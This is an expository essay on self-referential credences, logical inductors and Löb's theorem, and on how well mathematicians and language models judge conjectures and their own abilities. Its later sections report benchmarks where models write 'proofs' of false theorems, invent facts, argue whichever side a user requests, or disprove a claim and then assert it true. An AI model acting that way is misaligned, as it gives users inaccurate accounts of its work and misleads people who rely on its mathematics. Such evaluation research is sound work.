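Let χ be the sentence "the price of χ today is below 50 cents". Arithmetic can express χ because a program computes the prices and, as in Tarski's proof, formulas can refer to sentences by their code numbers. If the price is below 50 cents, χ is true and a share in it is worth $1; otherwise, χ is false and a share is worth nothing. So every price is wrong by at least 50 cents, and anyone who knows the exact price knows whether it is too high or too low.

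*Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2016) gives an everyday version, adapted from an example by Hilary Greaves. Alice's insecure boss will promote her only if she seems to lack confidence, and she is useless at pretending. She will get the promotion if and only if her credence that she will get it is below 1/2.

Alice can't both obey the probability axioms and be certain of her own credences. If her credence that she will be promoted is 0.3 and she is certain of this, she must be certain that she will be promoted, so her credence should be 1. If it is 0.7 and she is certain of this, she must be certain that she won't be promoted, so it should be 0. Every other number leads to the same kind of contradiction.

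Garrabrant and colleagues show how a logical inductor handles such sentences. For each day n, let χₙ be the sentence "the price of χₙ on day n is below 50 cents". The price of χₙ on day n approaches 50 cents as n grows. If it kept returning to 45 cents, χₙ would be true on those days, and a trader who bought at that price would gain 55 cents a share. If it kept returning to 55 cents, a trader who sold at that price would gain the same amount, because χₙ would be false.

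The traders' limited precision keeps them from exploiting the market when the price is very close to 50 cents. Their strategies must vary continuously with prices, so the market can settle at a price where they stop trading. Traders can make their strategies more precise every day, which forces that price ever closer to 50 cents.

If we replace 50 cents with 80 cents in these sentences, their prices approach 80 cents, and the fraction that are true keeps coming back toward 80%. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a very precise brain scanner asking you how likely it is that at 10 a.m. tomorrow you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. If you become confident that the claim is true, your confidence should drop, and if you become confident that it is false, your confidence in the claim should rise. You end up so close to 80% that you can't tell whether the scanner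 will show a probability below it.

### Why a theory can't prove its own reliability

A program that accepts only what it can prove has a related problem. Suppose it will keep proving theorems of Peano arithmetic tomorrow. To establish today that whatever it proves will be true, it would need to prove "if φ is provable, then φ" for each sentence φ.

A theorem by the logician Martin Löb, as Levine states it, is that if Peano arithmetic proves "if φ is provable, then φ", it also proves φ. Such proofs of reliability are therefore useless, because they exist only for sentences that Peano arithmetic already proves. If it could prove its own reliability for every sentence, including "0 = 1", it would prove that 0 = 1. This special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

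We can derive Löb's theorem from Gödel's by considering a slightly larger theory:

1. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves "if φ is provable, then φ" but does not prove φ.
2. Add "not φ" to the axioms. The larger theory is consistent, because deriving a contradiction from "not φ" would amount to proving φ.
3. The larger theory proves "φ is not provable in Peano arithmetic", which follows from "not φ" and the sentence in step 1.
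4. By the reasoning in step 2, this means that the larger theory is consistent. So it proves its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

A stronger theory can prove that Peano arithmetic is reliable, but it can't prove its own reliability either. A program that required a proof that a successor's theory is reliable before trusting that successor would have to give each successor a weaker theory than its own.

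Credences let a reasoner trust a theory without proving it reliable. As we saw, a logical inductor comes to trust that Peano arithmetic yields no contradiction within any computable number of symbols. Garrabrant and colleagues prove the same for every consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, including theories stronger than Peano arithmetic. They also prove that if a fast program lists a series of inconsistent theories, the inductor learns to distrust the nth by day n, even if the shortest contradictions are very long. This rules out trusting every theory until a contradiction appears, a strategy that would satisfy the first two theorems.

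### Self-knowledge with a margin of error

In 2013, MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced what it called a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem, found by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. Their paper, which *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains in detail, is about coherent credences P in a language that can refer to P itself. They require self-knowledge only up to a margin of error. Their reflection principle is that for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

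if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

A reasoner with credence 0.3 in φ must therefore be certain that this credence is between 0.29 and 0.31, and between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but need not be certain that it is exactly 0.3.

This is enough to avoid the contradiction. Let χ now be the sentence "P(χ) is below 1/2". If P(χ) were 0.3, the reasoner would be certain that P(χ) is below 0.4, and so certain of χ, which would require P(χ) to be 1. If P(χ) were 0.7, the reasoner would be certain that χ is false, which would require P(χ) to be 0. The only value left is 1/2. The reasoner must then be certain that P(χ) is within any given margin of 1/2, but can assign credence 1/2 to P(χ) being slightly below 1/2. If the principle also applied when P(φ) equals a or b, the reasoner would have to be certain that P(χ) is both above and below 1/2.

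The proof in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* uses a fixed-point theorem, which shows that such credences exist but not how to compute them. No program could compute them, because they are fully coherent credences about arithmetic.

The reasoner also can't believe that it satisfies the reflection principle. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence and an inner reflection principle* distinguishes an "outer" principle, which is true of P, from an "inner" principle, to which P assigns credence. P can assign probability 1 to its own coherence, but it must assign probability 0 to the claim that it is coherent and also satisfies the reflection principle.

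To see why, let χ now be "P(χ) is below 0.99". By the same argument as before, P(χ) must be exactly 0.99. Now let S be the claim that P is coherent and satisfies the reflection principle. The reasoner can follow this argument too, so it can prove that S implies P(χ) = 0.99, and therefore "not χ". But its credence in "not χ" is only 0.01, so its credence in S can be at most 0.01. The same argument works with numbers arbitrarily close to 1 in place of 0.99, so its credence in S must be 0. So although credences allow more self-knowledge than proofs do, they still face something like Löb's obstacle, because the reasoner can't believe S even if S is true.

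### Does self-reference make incoherence rational?

Christiano and his coauthors keep the probability axioms and give up exact self-knowledge. The philosopher Michael Caie argued in 2013 that a rational person may sometimes have to violate the axioms instead. The usual accuracy argument for the axioms compares sets of credences in every possible world. But Alice's credence determines whether she gets the promotion, so Caie would score each set of credences only in the world that would be actual if she had them.

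Suppose Alice has a credence of 1/2 in being promoted and 1/2 in not being promoted. She won't be promoted, so her squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, and no coherent credences do better. But if she raises her credence in not being promoted to 1, the outcome stays the same and her error falls to 0.25. This is the lowest error she can have, so by Caie's standard her credences should add up to 1.5.

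Campbell-Moore objects that the same standard has much stranger consequences:

- For the sentence "my credence in this sentence is above −1/4 and below 1/2", the most accurate credence is −1/4, unless we add a separate rule against negative credences.
- Alice should have a credence of 1/2 in "I will be promoted" and 0 in an obviously equivalent sentence, such as "I will be promoted or 0 = 1".
- The best credences depend on how we measure error, even among strictly proper scoring rules. In one example, the best options are credences of 0.6 in a sentence and 0.2 in its negation, or 0.5 and 0. The sentence is true in both cases. Squared error favors the first pair, by 0.20 to 0.25, while the logarithmic score favors the second, by 0.69 to 0.73.
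- For "my credence in this sentence is at most 1/2", the best credence is 1/2, which makes the sentence true. The reasoner is then only 50% confident of a true claim about its own credence.

Caie had also argued that the axioms conflict with self-knowledge. The last example weakens Caie's case by showing that dropping the axioms does not restore self-knowledge for someone who follows Caie's standard. According to PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers and their work, Campbell-Moore had already concluded in a 2015 reply to Caie that the axioms do not cause the failure.

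Betting doesn't settle the dispute, because a bookmaker who knows Alice's credence can make her lose money whatever it is. If it is at least 1/2, she won't get the promotion, so the bookmaker sells her a bet that she will. If it is lower, she will get it, so the bookmaker buys that bet from her. Campbell-Moore concludes that Alice should not bet at her credences here. Campbell-Moore also suggests that Alice use her current credences to judge how accurate other credences are, instead of asking what would happen if she adopted them.

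Others would not give Alice a single number. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* develops a theory in which some self-referring sentences have only a range of probabilities, and Bowen (2021) argues in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality* that people should suspend judgment about them.

Campbell-Moore's position seems right for beliefs, since a credence of −1/4, or credences that total 1.5, hardly describe how likely anyone thinks something is. Caie's scoring suits the question of which forecast to announce when the announcement affects the outcome. But announcing a forecast is an action, so the forecaster has more to consider than accuracy.

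### What a logical inductor learns about itself

Logical inductors also have self-knowledge with a margin of error, and their prices, unlike the credences of Christiano and his coauthors, can be computed by a program. Garrabrant and colleagues prove three main results about a sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … that a program can write out in polynomial time. All three hold only in the limit as n grows, and they give no bound on how large n must be.

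**Present prices.** On day n, the inductor can price the claim that φₙ's price that day is between 60 and 70 cents. For any efficiently computable margin that shrinks toward zero, the inductor becomes nearly certain of the claim on days when the price is inside the range by more than the margin, and nearly certain that the claim is false on days when the price is outside by more than the margin. The theorem guarantees nothing when the price is within the margin of 60 or 70 cents. The ends of the range may change from day to day, and may even depend continuously on the market's prices.

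As n grows, the difference between the inductor's price for φₙ on day n and the price it expects φₙ to have on a later day f(n) approaches zero, provided a program can compute f(n) in a number of steps polynomial in f(n). For example, a price of 40 cents today is compatible with equal chances of a fall to 10 cents or a rise to 70. If the inductor expected the price to rise to 60 cents on average, traders could profit by buying now and selling later.

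By a property called **self-trust**, the probability that the inductor assigns to φₙ on day n, given that φₙ's price on day f(n) will be above p, is roughly at least p. So even if φₙ costs 5 cents today, the inductor would value it at 95 cents or more on the condition that its later price is above 95 cents.

Taken literally, this last statement is false for self-referring sentences. Let φₙ be "the price of φₙ on day f(n) will be below 50 cents". If the later price is 50 cents or more, φₙ is false, so the inductor should price it at 0 given that condition. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore replace the sharp condition "above p" with a weight that rises gradually from 0 to 1 as the later price passes p. The inductor assigns φₙ a probability close to 0 given that its later price will be exactly 50 cents, but about one half given only that the later price will be extremely close to 50 cents.

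A reasoner can trust its later beliefs without being able to predict them. Suppose that on day n an inductor gives a price of 10 cents to the claim that some distant digit of π is a 7, and that it will finish calculating the digit by day f(n). It expects the later price to be near $1 with probability 1/10 and near $0 with probability 9/10, which averages 10 cents. It can't yet tell which of these the price will be, but it trusts the later price completely, since it would pay nearly $1 for the claim now on the condition that the later price is near $1.

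People can also predict a future belief without trusting it. If Dr. Smart, the logician in Skipper's example, knew that a drug would make her certain of L tomorrow whether or not her proof was correct, she could predict her certainty, but that would give her no reason to be certain of L today. The theorem on self-trust does not cover such cases because it assumes that the later prices come from the same unexploitable market, not from a damaged copy of it.

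### Predictions that affect the answer

A reasoner needs different methods to predict its later beliefs, outputs it could find by running itself in full, and outputs that depend on the prediction.

A reasoner that trusts its later credence in a claim can use its current credence as the expected value of the later one. It can predict an output that it could find by running itself with the same methods it uses for any slow program, because the output is a fixed mathematical fact. Suppose a program takes an hour to approve or reject a file, and it has approved 80% of similar files. A credence of 0.8 that it will approve this one is reasonable until someone finds a better argument. The program has no advantage in predicting its own decision over an outsider with the same code, records and computing time.

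If the output depends on the prediction, even unlimited computing time may not settle what to predict. Suppose a program receives a forecast x, the probability that it will return "yes", and then follows one of these rules:

| Rule | Forecasts with no error |
|---|---|
| Return "yes" whatever x is | 1 |
| Return "yes" if x is below 1/2, otherwise "no" | None |
| Return "yes" if x is at least 1/2, otherwise "no" | 0 and 1 |

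The middle rule describes Alice's situation. Under the last rule, a forecast of 1 makes the program return "yes" and a forecast of 0 makes it return "no", so both are perfectly accurate. Requiring prices to be unexploitable doesn't determine which forecast to make either. A price of $1 makes the sentence "the price of this sentence today is at least 50 cents" true, and a price of $0 makes it false, so no trader can profit from either price.

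The choice of forecast can determine whether a task gets done. Suppose an AI agent forecasts whether it will complete a task, and starts only if the forecast is at least 1/2. If it always succeeds when it starts, then forecasts of 0 and 1 are equally accurate, but only the forecast of 1 gets the work done. If it succeeds 70% of the time when it starts, the more accurate forecast leads to the worse outcome. A forecast of 0.7 is calibrated but has an expected squared error of 0.21, while a forecast of 0 has no error because the agent never starts. We can avoid this by asking for the probability of success if the agent tries, which is 0.7 whatever it decides.

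Sometimes logic determines which self-fulfilling prediction comes true. Levine describes a game in which two programs, each able to read the other's code, choose whether to cooperate. Each does better by refusing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. A program called FairBot cooperates if and only if it finds a proof in Peano arithmetic that the other program will cooperate. When two FairBots meet, it seems they could either both find proofs and cooperate or both find none and refuse.

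Löb's theorem, which stops a consistent theory from proving its own reliability, also shows that the two FairBots cooperate. Let φ be "both FairBots cooperate". If φ has a proof, each FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes φ true. Peano arithmetic can verify this reasoning, so it proves "if φ is provable, then φ", and by Löb's theorem it proves φ.

FairBot may search forever, but a version by the mathematician Andrew Critch searches only proofs of up to k symbols, and two copies of it cooperate if k is large enough. How large k must be is an open problem. Instead of searching for proofs, the programs could run each other's code, and each would have a small chance of acting without running the other. Without that chance, they would never finish. If the chance is 10%, the chain of simulations is about ten levels long on average.

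### Can language models predict themselves?

A language model can find out its own answer by giving it, so researchers testing its self-knowledge ask for a prediction first. In one task from *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), for example, the model predicts an output by naming the first, second or third word of the answer it would give to a question, without working through the answer. In another, it predicts a later belief, namely the probabilities it will give to two actions in an ethical dilemma after reasoning step by step.

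A model's accurate predictions about itself don't show that it has special access to itself, because an outsider who has studied its behavior might do just as well. In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues tested this in *Looking Inward*. They trained one model to predict properties of its own answers to hypothetical prompts, and a second model to predict the first model's answers. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reports that the first model's predictions were more accurate than the second's.

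Another possible explanation for this result is that models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, as argued in later work described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). Every model is most similar to itself, so it will usually be its own best predictor even if it never examines its own workings. The later work found no further advantage in self-prediction after accounting for similarity.

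The most useful prediction for an agent deciding what to attempt is whether it will succeed. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models for the probability that they would solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks, then, separately, had them try the tasks. They turned off hidden reasoning, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before predicting. Every model overestimated its success rate.

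Most models could still tell easier tasks from harder ones to some extent. Barkan and colleagues measured this by the chance that a model had given a higher probability of success to a task it solved than to one it failed. Random guessing would score 0.5, and most models scored above that. More capable models were not generally better at this, although Anthropic's successive Claude models did improve.

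In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave each model nine job offers in a row. The model gained $1 for each accepted task it solved and lost $1 for each it failed. They chose the tasks so that each model could solve about half of them, which meant that accepting everything would earn nothing on average and perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per offer. Over 512 runs, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the offers, and its profits rose. GPT 4.1 hardly changed its behavior and stayed near zero. Every model's average predicted chance of success remained above 50%, even after it had seen itself fail half the time. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates, so the poor results came mainly from the estimates.

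The third experiment gave ten models 499 longer programming tasks and asked them to re-estimate their chance of success after every step. Barkan and colleagues expected the estimates to improve, but all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others. A logical inductor eventually avoids this kind of predictable drift, because the probability it assigns today matches the probability it expects to assign later.

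These models date from 2025 or earlier. Barkan and colleagues had no outside predictor for comparison and relied on the models' self-reports, although these did predict the models' decisions well. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) found similar weaknesses in other kinds of self-prediction. Models had trouble predicting whether they would refuse a request or find a question hard. When asked to write questions they would fail to answer, nearly all of them wrote factual questions whose answers they clearly knew.

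### Does a model beat an outside predictor?

The 2026 studies mostly find that a model predicts its own outputs no better than an outside predictor that has learned from the same evidence. The clearest test, *Would this change your answer?* (2026), used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each learned from the same kind of data to predict how changes to a prompt would affect its own answers and, separately, the other model's. Training made each model much better at predicting its own answers in new cases, but the other model, trained on the same data, predicted those answers equally well.

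*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested whether models' self-descriptions predict their behavior in other contexts, using an outside view of behavior as a baseline. It concluded that these self-descriptions are generic and found no sign that more capable models describe themselves better.

Simple classifiers can also use a model's internal activity (the numbers it computes while processing a question) to predict whether its answer is correct. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) compared classifiers that use the model's own activity with classifiers that use another model's activity on the same question. In mathematical reasoning, the two were about equally accurate, even on questions where one model succeeded and the other failed. So a model's internal activity seems to reflect a mathematical problem's general difficulty more than anything particular to that model.

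Some evidence suggests that language models can report how they make decisions. *Can LLMs Introspect?* describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to choose between options using randomly chosen weights for each feature. The models then reported how much each feature mattered, and their reports correlated with the weights they actually used at 0.54 and 0.50. The correlations for untrained models were only 0.10 and −0.01, so the trained models could not have guessed the weights from common sense. But the training may have taught the models facts about their preferences, which they then recalled without observing how they make decisions.

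*Introspective Coupling* (2026) avoids part of this problem. It trained models to predict their own behavior using a fixed set of answers, while the training gradually changed that behavior. The models' predictions came to match their new behavior better than the behavior described in the training data. An outsider who had learned only from the old answers would have had no direct information about the change. This is the best recent evidence that a model can use internal information to predict its own behavior, but it doesn't show that the model would predict better than an outsider who could also see the new behavior.

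*Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, calls the evidence on privileged access mixed. It cites Song and colleagues, who compared models' judgments about whether sentences were grammatical with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

A model without special access to itself need not be biased in its own favor. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026), models proposed ideas for improving small machine-learning systems and predicted how well their own and other models' ideas would work. After adjustment for each model's general optimism, models' predictions for their own ideas were only 0.01 standard deviations higher than other models' predictions for the same ideas (95% interval −0.06 to 0.08).

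## How reliable are actual credences about conjectures, proofs and code?

Mathematicians seem to guess right about most famous problems, but AI systems refuted two long-standing beliefs in 2026. Too few mathematicians have recorded their credences to show whether they are calibrated. Language models are easier to test. In one 2025 study, even the best model claimed to prove more than a quarter of the false theorems researchers gave it. The best models of late 2026 rarely do this, but they often fail to identify false statements.

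### Votes on P versus NP

The P versus NP question asks whether a program can solve in polynomial time every problem whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time. Most computer scientists think the answer is no, or P ≠ NP. The computer scientist William Gasarch has polled researchers three times, and Hemaspaandra and Gasarch, in *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*, give the number of people who chose each answer:

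| Poll | P ≠ NP | P = NP | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| 2012 | 126 | 12 | 13 |
| 2019 | 109 | 15 | 0 |

The share of poll respondents who chose P ≠ NP rose from 61% to 88%. Some of the rise may come from a change in format, since people answered the earlier polls by email in their own words, while the last poll used an online form with yes and no boxes.

These shares show how many respondents lean towards each answer, not how confident they are. The 88% who chose P ≠ NP in 2019 may have had credences anywhere from just over 0.5 to 1, and the other 12% anywhere from 0 to just under 0.5. The average credence could therefore have been as low as 0.44 or as high as 0.94. Among people known to have thought seriously about the problem, 99% chose P ≠ NP, but that share doesn't measure their confidence either.

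Some poll respondents also gave incoherent answers. If P = NP, then the polynomial hierarchy, a series of apparently harder and harder classes of problems, collapses. Of the ten people who believed that P = NP and answered a question about the hierarchy, two said that it does not collapse. No coherent credences could make both P = NP and the hierarchy not collapsing more likely than not. Gasarch thinks the two were confused.

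Another question asked people who believed that P ≠ NP to imagine hearing from experts that someone had settled the problem, but not which way. Of the 89 people who answered, 72 stayed with P ≠ NP and 17 switched to P = NP. Switching can be reasonable, because someone might find a clever algorithm any day, while a proof that none exists seems far off. Suppose your credence in P ≠ NP is 0.95, and you think a proof is ten times as likely to appear tomorrow if P = NP as if P ≠ NP. When you hear the news, your credence should fall to 0.95/(0.95 + 10 × 0.05), or about 0.66.

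A person's credence in a conjecture can differ from their credence that it will turn out true if someone settles it soon. Checking credences against a list of settled problems tests only the second.

### What the results of 2026 tested

The Riemann hypothesis turned out to be true, as most people expected. Scientific American's *Do you think the Riemann Hypothesis is true?* reported that most mathematicians believed it. In late 2024, 63 forecasters answering Metaculus' *Will the Riemann Hypothesis be proved true* gave it a combined probability of 92%, assuming someone settles it by 2100. Alpöge and Claude proved it in November 2026, so that forecast has a squared error of 0.0064, compared with 0.25 for a credence of one half. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer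 can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof checkers the next day.

Beliefs about multiplication were less accurate. In 1971, Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured that some algorithm can multiply two n-digit numbers in about n log n steps. David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven confirmed this in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)* by finding one. According to CNRS, the French national research agency, the other half of the problem was to prove that no faster algorithm exists. Harvey wrote in October 2026 that n log n had been widely believed to be the best possible. That month OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that takes very slightly fewer steps, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse*.

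A broader belief about multiplication has not been refuted. Communications of the ACM had reported that no one thought multiplication could be done in roughly n steps, which would make it about as fast as addition. The new algorithm is much slower than that.

The other refuted belief is Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture that n points in a plane have at most n^(1+o(1)) pairs exactly one unit apart, where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. The number of pairs would then grow hardly faster than n. Aaronson (2026), in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, describes how an OpenAI model refuted the conjecture in May 2026 by constructing sets of points with n^(1+ε) such pairs, where ε is about 10^−38. Will Sawin soon raised the exponent to about 1.014. For a million points, ignoring constant factors, n^1.014 is only about 21% more than n, so checking small cases would hardly have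 revealed the failure.

In both cases the exact claim failed by a small margin, and a vaguer one survived. Since an exact claim implies the vaguer one, its credence should never be higher and may need to be much lower. I suspect people who say they are confident of a conjecture often mean the vaguer version.

### Forecasts of when

Forecasters had more trouble with dates. In Manifold's small betting market *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, the price of "no proof" was 86% in October 2025 and still 75% in February 2026. In June 2026, Weinzierl's *Manifold Creator* page listed a price of 27% for a solution by 2030 to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Three months later, OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* constructed a flow that starts from rest and reaches unbounded speed in finite time.

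Some forecasts look better. Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* stood at 58% in January 2025. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous problems, each with a $1 million prize. In clearthis and Caracoa's *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, forecasters gave a 1% chance that an AI system would do so before July 2025, and none did.

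One commenter on Manifold's *Will at least one of the remaining Millenium Problems be solved* used a sensible method with the wrong reference class. They counted one solution in about 500 problem-years, which gives a probability of about 8% for six open problems over seven years. But almost all of those problem-years came from a time when only people were working on the problems. Another commenter pointed out that a second market on the same question had a different price, and invited readers to make a Dutch book.

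The price of a bet also depends on its terms. The Riemann market requires peer review and publication in a prestigious journal. A trader could therefore have been sure that a proof was coming but doubted that it would meet these requirements in time.

### How much can a few cases show?

Suppose a mathematician had a credence of 0.95 in each of the Riemann hypothesis, the optimality of n log n and Erdős's conjecture. Two of the three were false. If the three were independent and the credences calibrated, the chance of two or more being false would be about 0.7%.

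I picked these cases after seeing the results, so they are weak evidence against the mathematician's reliability. Someone with a credence of 0.95 in each of 100 conjectures should expect about five to fail, and the failures get the most attention. A fair test would record credences in advance and count every listed conjecture that was later settled. Blog posts such as *Guess Which Way?* (2024) have the opposite bias, toward correct guesses, because their examples come from memory. That post mentions that people had guessed the four color theorem correctly before its proof.

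If the true frequency is 90%, the list would need about 140 independent cases for the gap between 90% and 95% to reach two standard errors. Conjectures are not independent, however, since one new method can settle several at once. For multiplication and unit distances, nobody seems to have recorded a numerical credence, only a widespread opinion. So the results of 2026 refute a credence of 1 in either belief and are some evidence against credences like 0.999, but we can't tell from them whether mathematicians should have said 0.8 or 0.95.

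### Asking models to prove false theorems

Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, had a language model turn problems from 2025 mathematics competitions into plausible but false statements, which an International Mathematical Olympiad medalist checked and reworded. They then asked eleven models to prove the 501 false statements, and used another model to judge whether each response identified the flaw.

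GPT-5 did best, but it still "proved" 28.5% of the false statements, compared with 33.1% for Gemini 3 Pro and 70.1% for DeepSeek V3.1. The rate also depended on difficulty. On the proof problems, GPT-5 accepted 20.8% of the false statements when it could solve the original problem and 47.2% when it couldn't.

These figures do not measure belief. When asked to prove the negations of the same statements, Qwen3-4B, a small model, tried to do so in 97.7% of cases. It produced arguments for whichever side the user requested. A written proof is therefore weak evidence about the model's credence, and even weaker evidence about whether the theorem is true.

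Human graders found similar behavior in university mathematics. In one problem from *QEDBENCH* (2026), a theorem about networks was false in one direction, and several models invented facts to prove it. Given another false statement, the model o3-deep-research did all the work needed to disprove it, then asserted that it was correct.

The newest models behave very differently. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (*Beyond Benchmarks*, 2026) run a monthly test called BrokenArXiv, which now uses claims that a recent research paper has refuted, such as a disproved conjecture. A model gets 3 points for saying that the claim is false, 2 for admitting that it can't prove the claim or has changed it, 1 for changing it without saying so, and 0 for claiming to have proved it. A model that always admitted that it couldn't prove the claim would score 66.7%. The table compares the August 2026 scores with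 those on ArXivMath, a test of research questions with a single correct answer.

| Model | Correct answers (ArXivMath) | Handling of false claims (BrokenArXiv) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.5% | 86.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 86.0% | 77.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.5% | 54.2% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.9% | 64.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 43.9% | 46.7% |

Gemini 4 Argon answers far more questions correctly than Kimi K3.1 Pro but handles false claims worse. Both score below a model that always gives up. Greater mathematical ability evidently isn't enough to make a model report its limits.

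GPT-6 Astra never claimed a proof in its 168 responses to the August claims. It called the claim false in 77 and said it couldn't find a proof in the other 91. It also labeled all 13 of its wrong answers on ArXivMath as guesses. This is a large improvement, although BrokenArXiv and BrokenMath use different problems, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. But a user can't tell from the label "guess" whether to assign an answer a probability of 0.3 or 0.7. To measure calibration, we would also need to know how many correct answers were labeled as guesses.

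### Three ways to read a model's confidence

Suppose we ask a model whether a certain program ever returns 7, and it answers no. We can get a number for its confidence in at least three ways:

- **Stated confidence** is what the model writes when we ask how sure it is, such as "90%".
- **Token probability** is the probability the model gave to the word "no" at the moment of writing it, perhaps 0.98. (A token is a word or part of a word.)
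- **Agreement** is the share of repeated attempts that end in the same answer, perhaps 11 out of 16, or 0.69.

These numbers measure different things, and extra reasoning affects each differently. If a model answers immediately, the token probability may reflect its uncertainty about the program. If it first writes two pages of argument ending in "so the program never returns 7", the token probability mostly measures whether the answer fits that argument, so the probability of "no" will be close to 1 even if there is a mistake on the first page.

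Agreement between attempts remains more reliable, because each attempt starts afresh and can make different mistakes. Longer reasoning can remove careless slips, which raises both agreement and accuracy. But sixteen attempts that share a false assumption will agree on a wrong answer.

Stated confidence can at least be about the whole argument, since the model can consider all of it before giving a number, but that doesn't make the number useful. Petrov and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each false statement from two Qwen models and kept the one with either the highest or the lowest stated confidence. Keeping the larger model's least confident responses worked best, reducing false proofs by 6.4 percentage points. The other versions had little effect or increased false proofs. A measure that used the models' internals didn't help.

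Extra computation did help when the models used it to check their work. Qwen3-4B "proved" 55.5% of the false statements in a single attempt. Repeatedly checking and revising its own work lowered this to 43.1%, and warning the model that the statement might be false lowered it further, to 32.1%. All the models in the main test already had their maximum reasoning budget, so they could not do more reasoning of the same kind.

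### Training with checked answers

Rewarding a model only for correct final answers doesn't train it to state its confidence accurately. If it has a 60% chance of being right, its average reward is the same whether it says "60%" or "100%". Such training can also concentrate the model's probability on a single answer, which raises token probabilities and agreement among its sampled answers even on questions it gets wrong.

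A strictly proper scoring rule corrects the first problem. Suppose we subtract the squared error of the stated confidence from the reward. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% confidence lowers the reward by 0.24 on average and stating 100% lowers it by 0.40, so the accurate statement gets the higher reward. Petrov and colleagues mention 2025 work in which Damani and colleagues trained models to report uncertainty in their final answers.

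Rewarding agreement among samples is riskier. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) points out that this differs from rewarding coherent probabilities for related claims. If a model always answers "no", its samples agree perfectly, even though it answers "no" to both a claim and its negation.

Training on examples of good behavior has had mixed results. Petrov and colleagues collected 13,000 examples and trained Qwen3-4B on a subset, 90% of which showed how to handle a false statement. Its rate of false proofs fell only from 55.5% to 50.9%. Dekoninck and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-2B, on a stronger model's responses to almost 6,000 questions from older papers. Its score rose by 10.6 percentage points on true-or-false claims, but by only 2.8 points on questions with a final answer. It may be easier to teach a model to judge a claim than to refuse a user's request to prove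 a false one.

### Tests that need no answers

We can't score a credence in an open conjecture for accuracy, but we can check whether credences in several related claims are consistent. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) uses the Dutch book argument as a test, measuring inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster.

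They imagined a market that uses the model's probabilities as its opening prices. A trader who moves the price of a claim from p to p′ gains ln p′ − ln p dollars if the claim is true, and ln(1 − p′) − ln(1 − p) if it is false. Take the reasoner with a credence of 0.6 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation. The trader moves both prices to 0.5. Exactly one of the two is true, so the trader gets

ln(0.5/0.6) + ln(0.5/0.4) = −0.182 + 0.223 = 0.041,

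or about 4 cents, whatever happens. Credences of 0.5 and 0.6 would yield about 1 cent, and Paleka and colleagues counted anything from there up as a failure. The measure is stricter near the extremes. Credences of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but they yield almost 6 cents. This suits mathematics, where people and models often give credences close to 0 or 1.

Among models from 2024, the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate, but how closely the two were related varied by consistency check and question set. Of ten checks, the best predictor of accuracy was whether Pr(A) times Pr(B given A) equals Pr(A and B). Violations of this rule correlated at 0.92 with squared error on questions from forecasting sites and at 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For the check that the probabilities of a claim and its negation sum to 1, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36,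 so on the news questions the models that did better on this check were, if anything, less accurate.

Paleka and colleagues built a version of GPT-4o-mini that asked itself related questions and adjusted its answers to remove the trader's profit. It became more consistent on the rules it had corrected for, but neither its consistency on other rules nor its accuracy reliably improved. A forecaster can be consistent without being accurate. For example, one that assigns 50% to everything passes the negation check perfectly.

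Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, checked all the implications of the probability axioms at once, for 14 questions about a stock's return on the next day. In one case, GPT-OSS-120B gave these probabilities:

- a fall of up to one standard deviation: 0.4000
- a rise of less than one standard deviation: 0.3833
- one or the other: 0.8167

A trader can buy $1 bets on the first two for a total of 78.33 cents and sell a $1 bet on the third for 81.67 cents. The payouts cancel, so the trader keeps 3.34 cents, or about 1.1 cents per dollar staked across the three bets.

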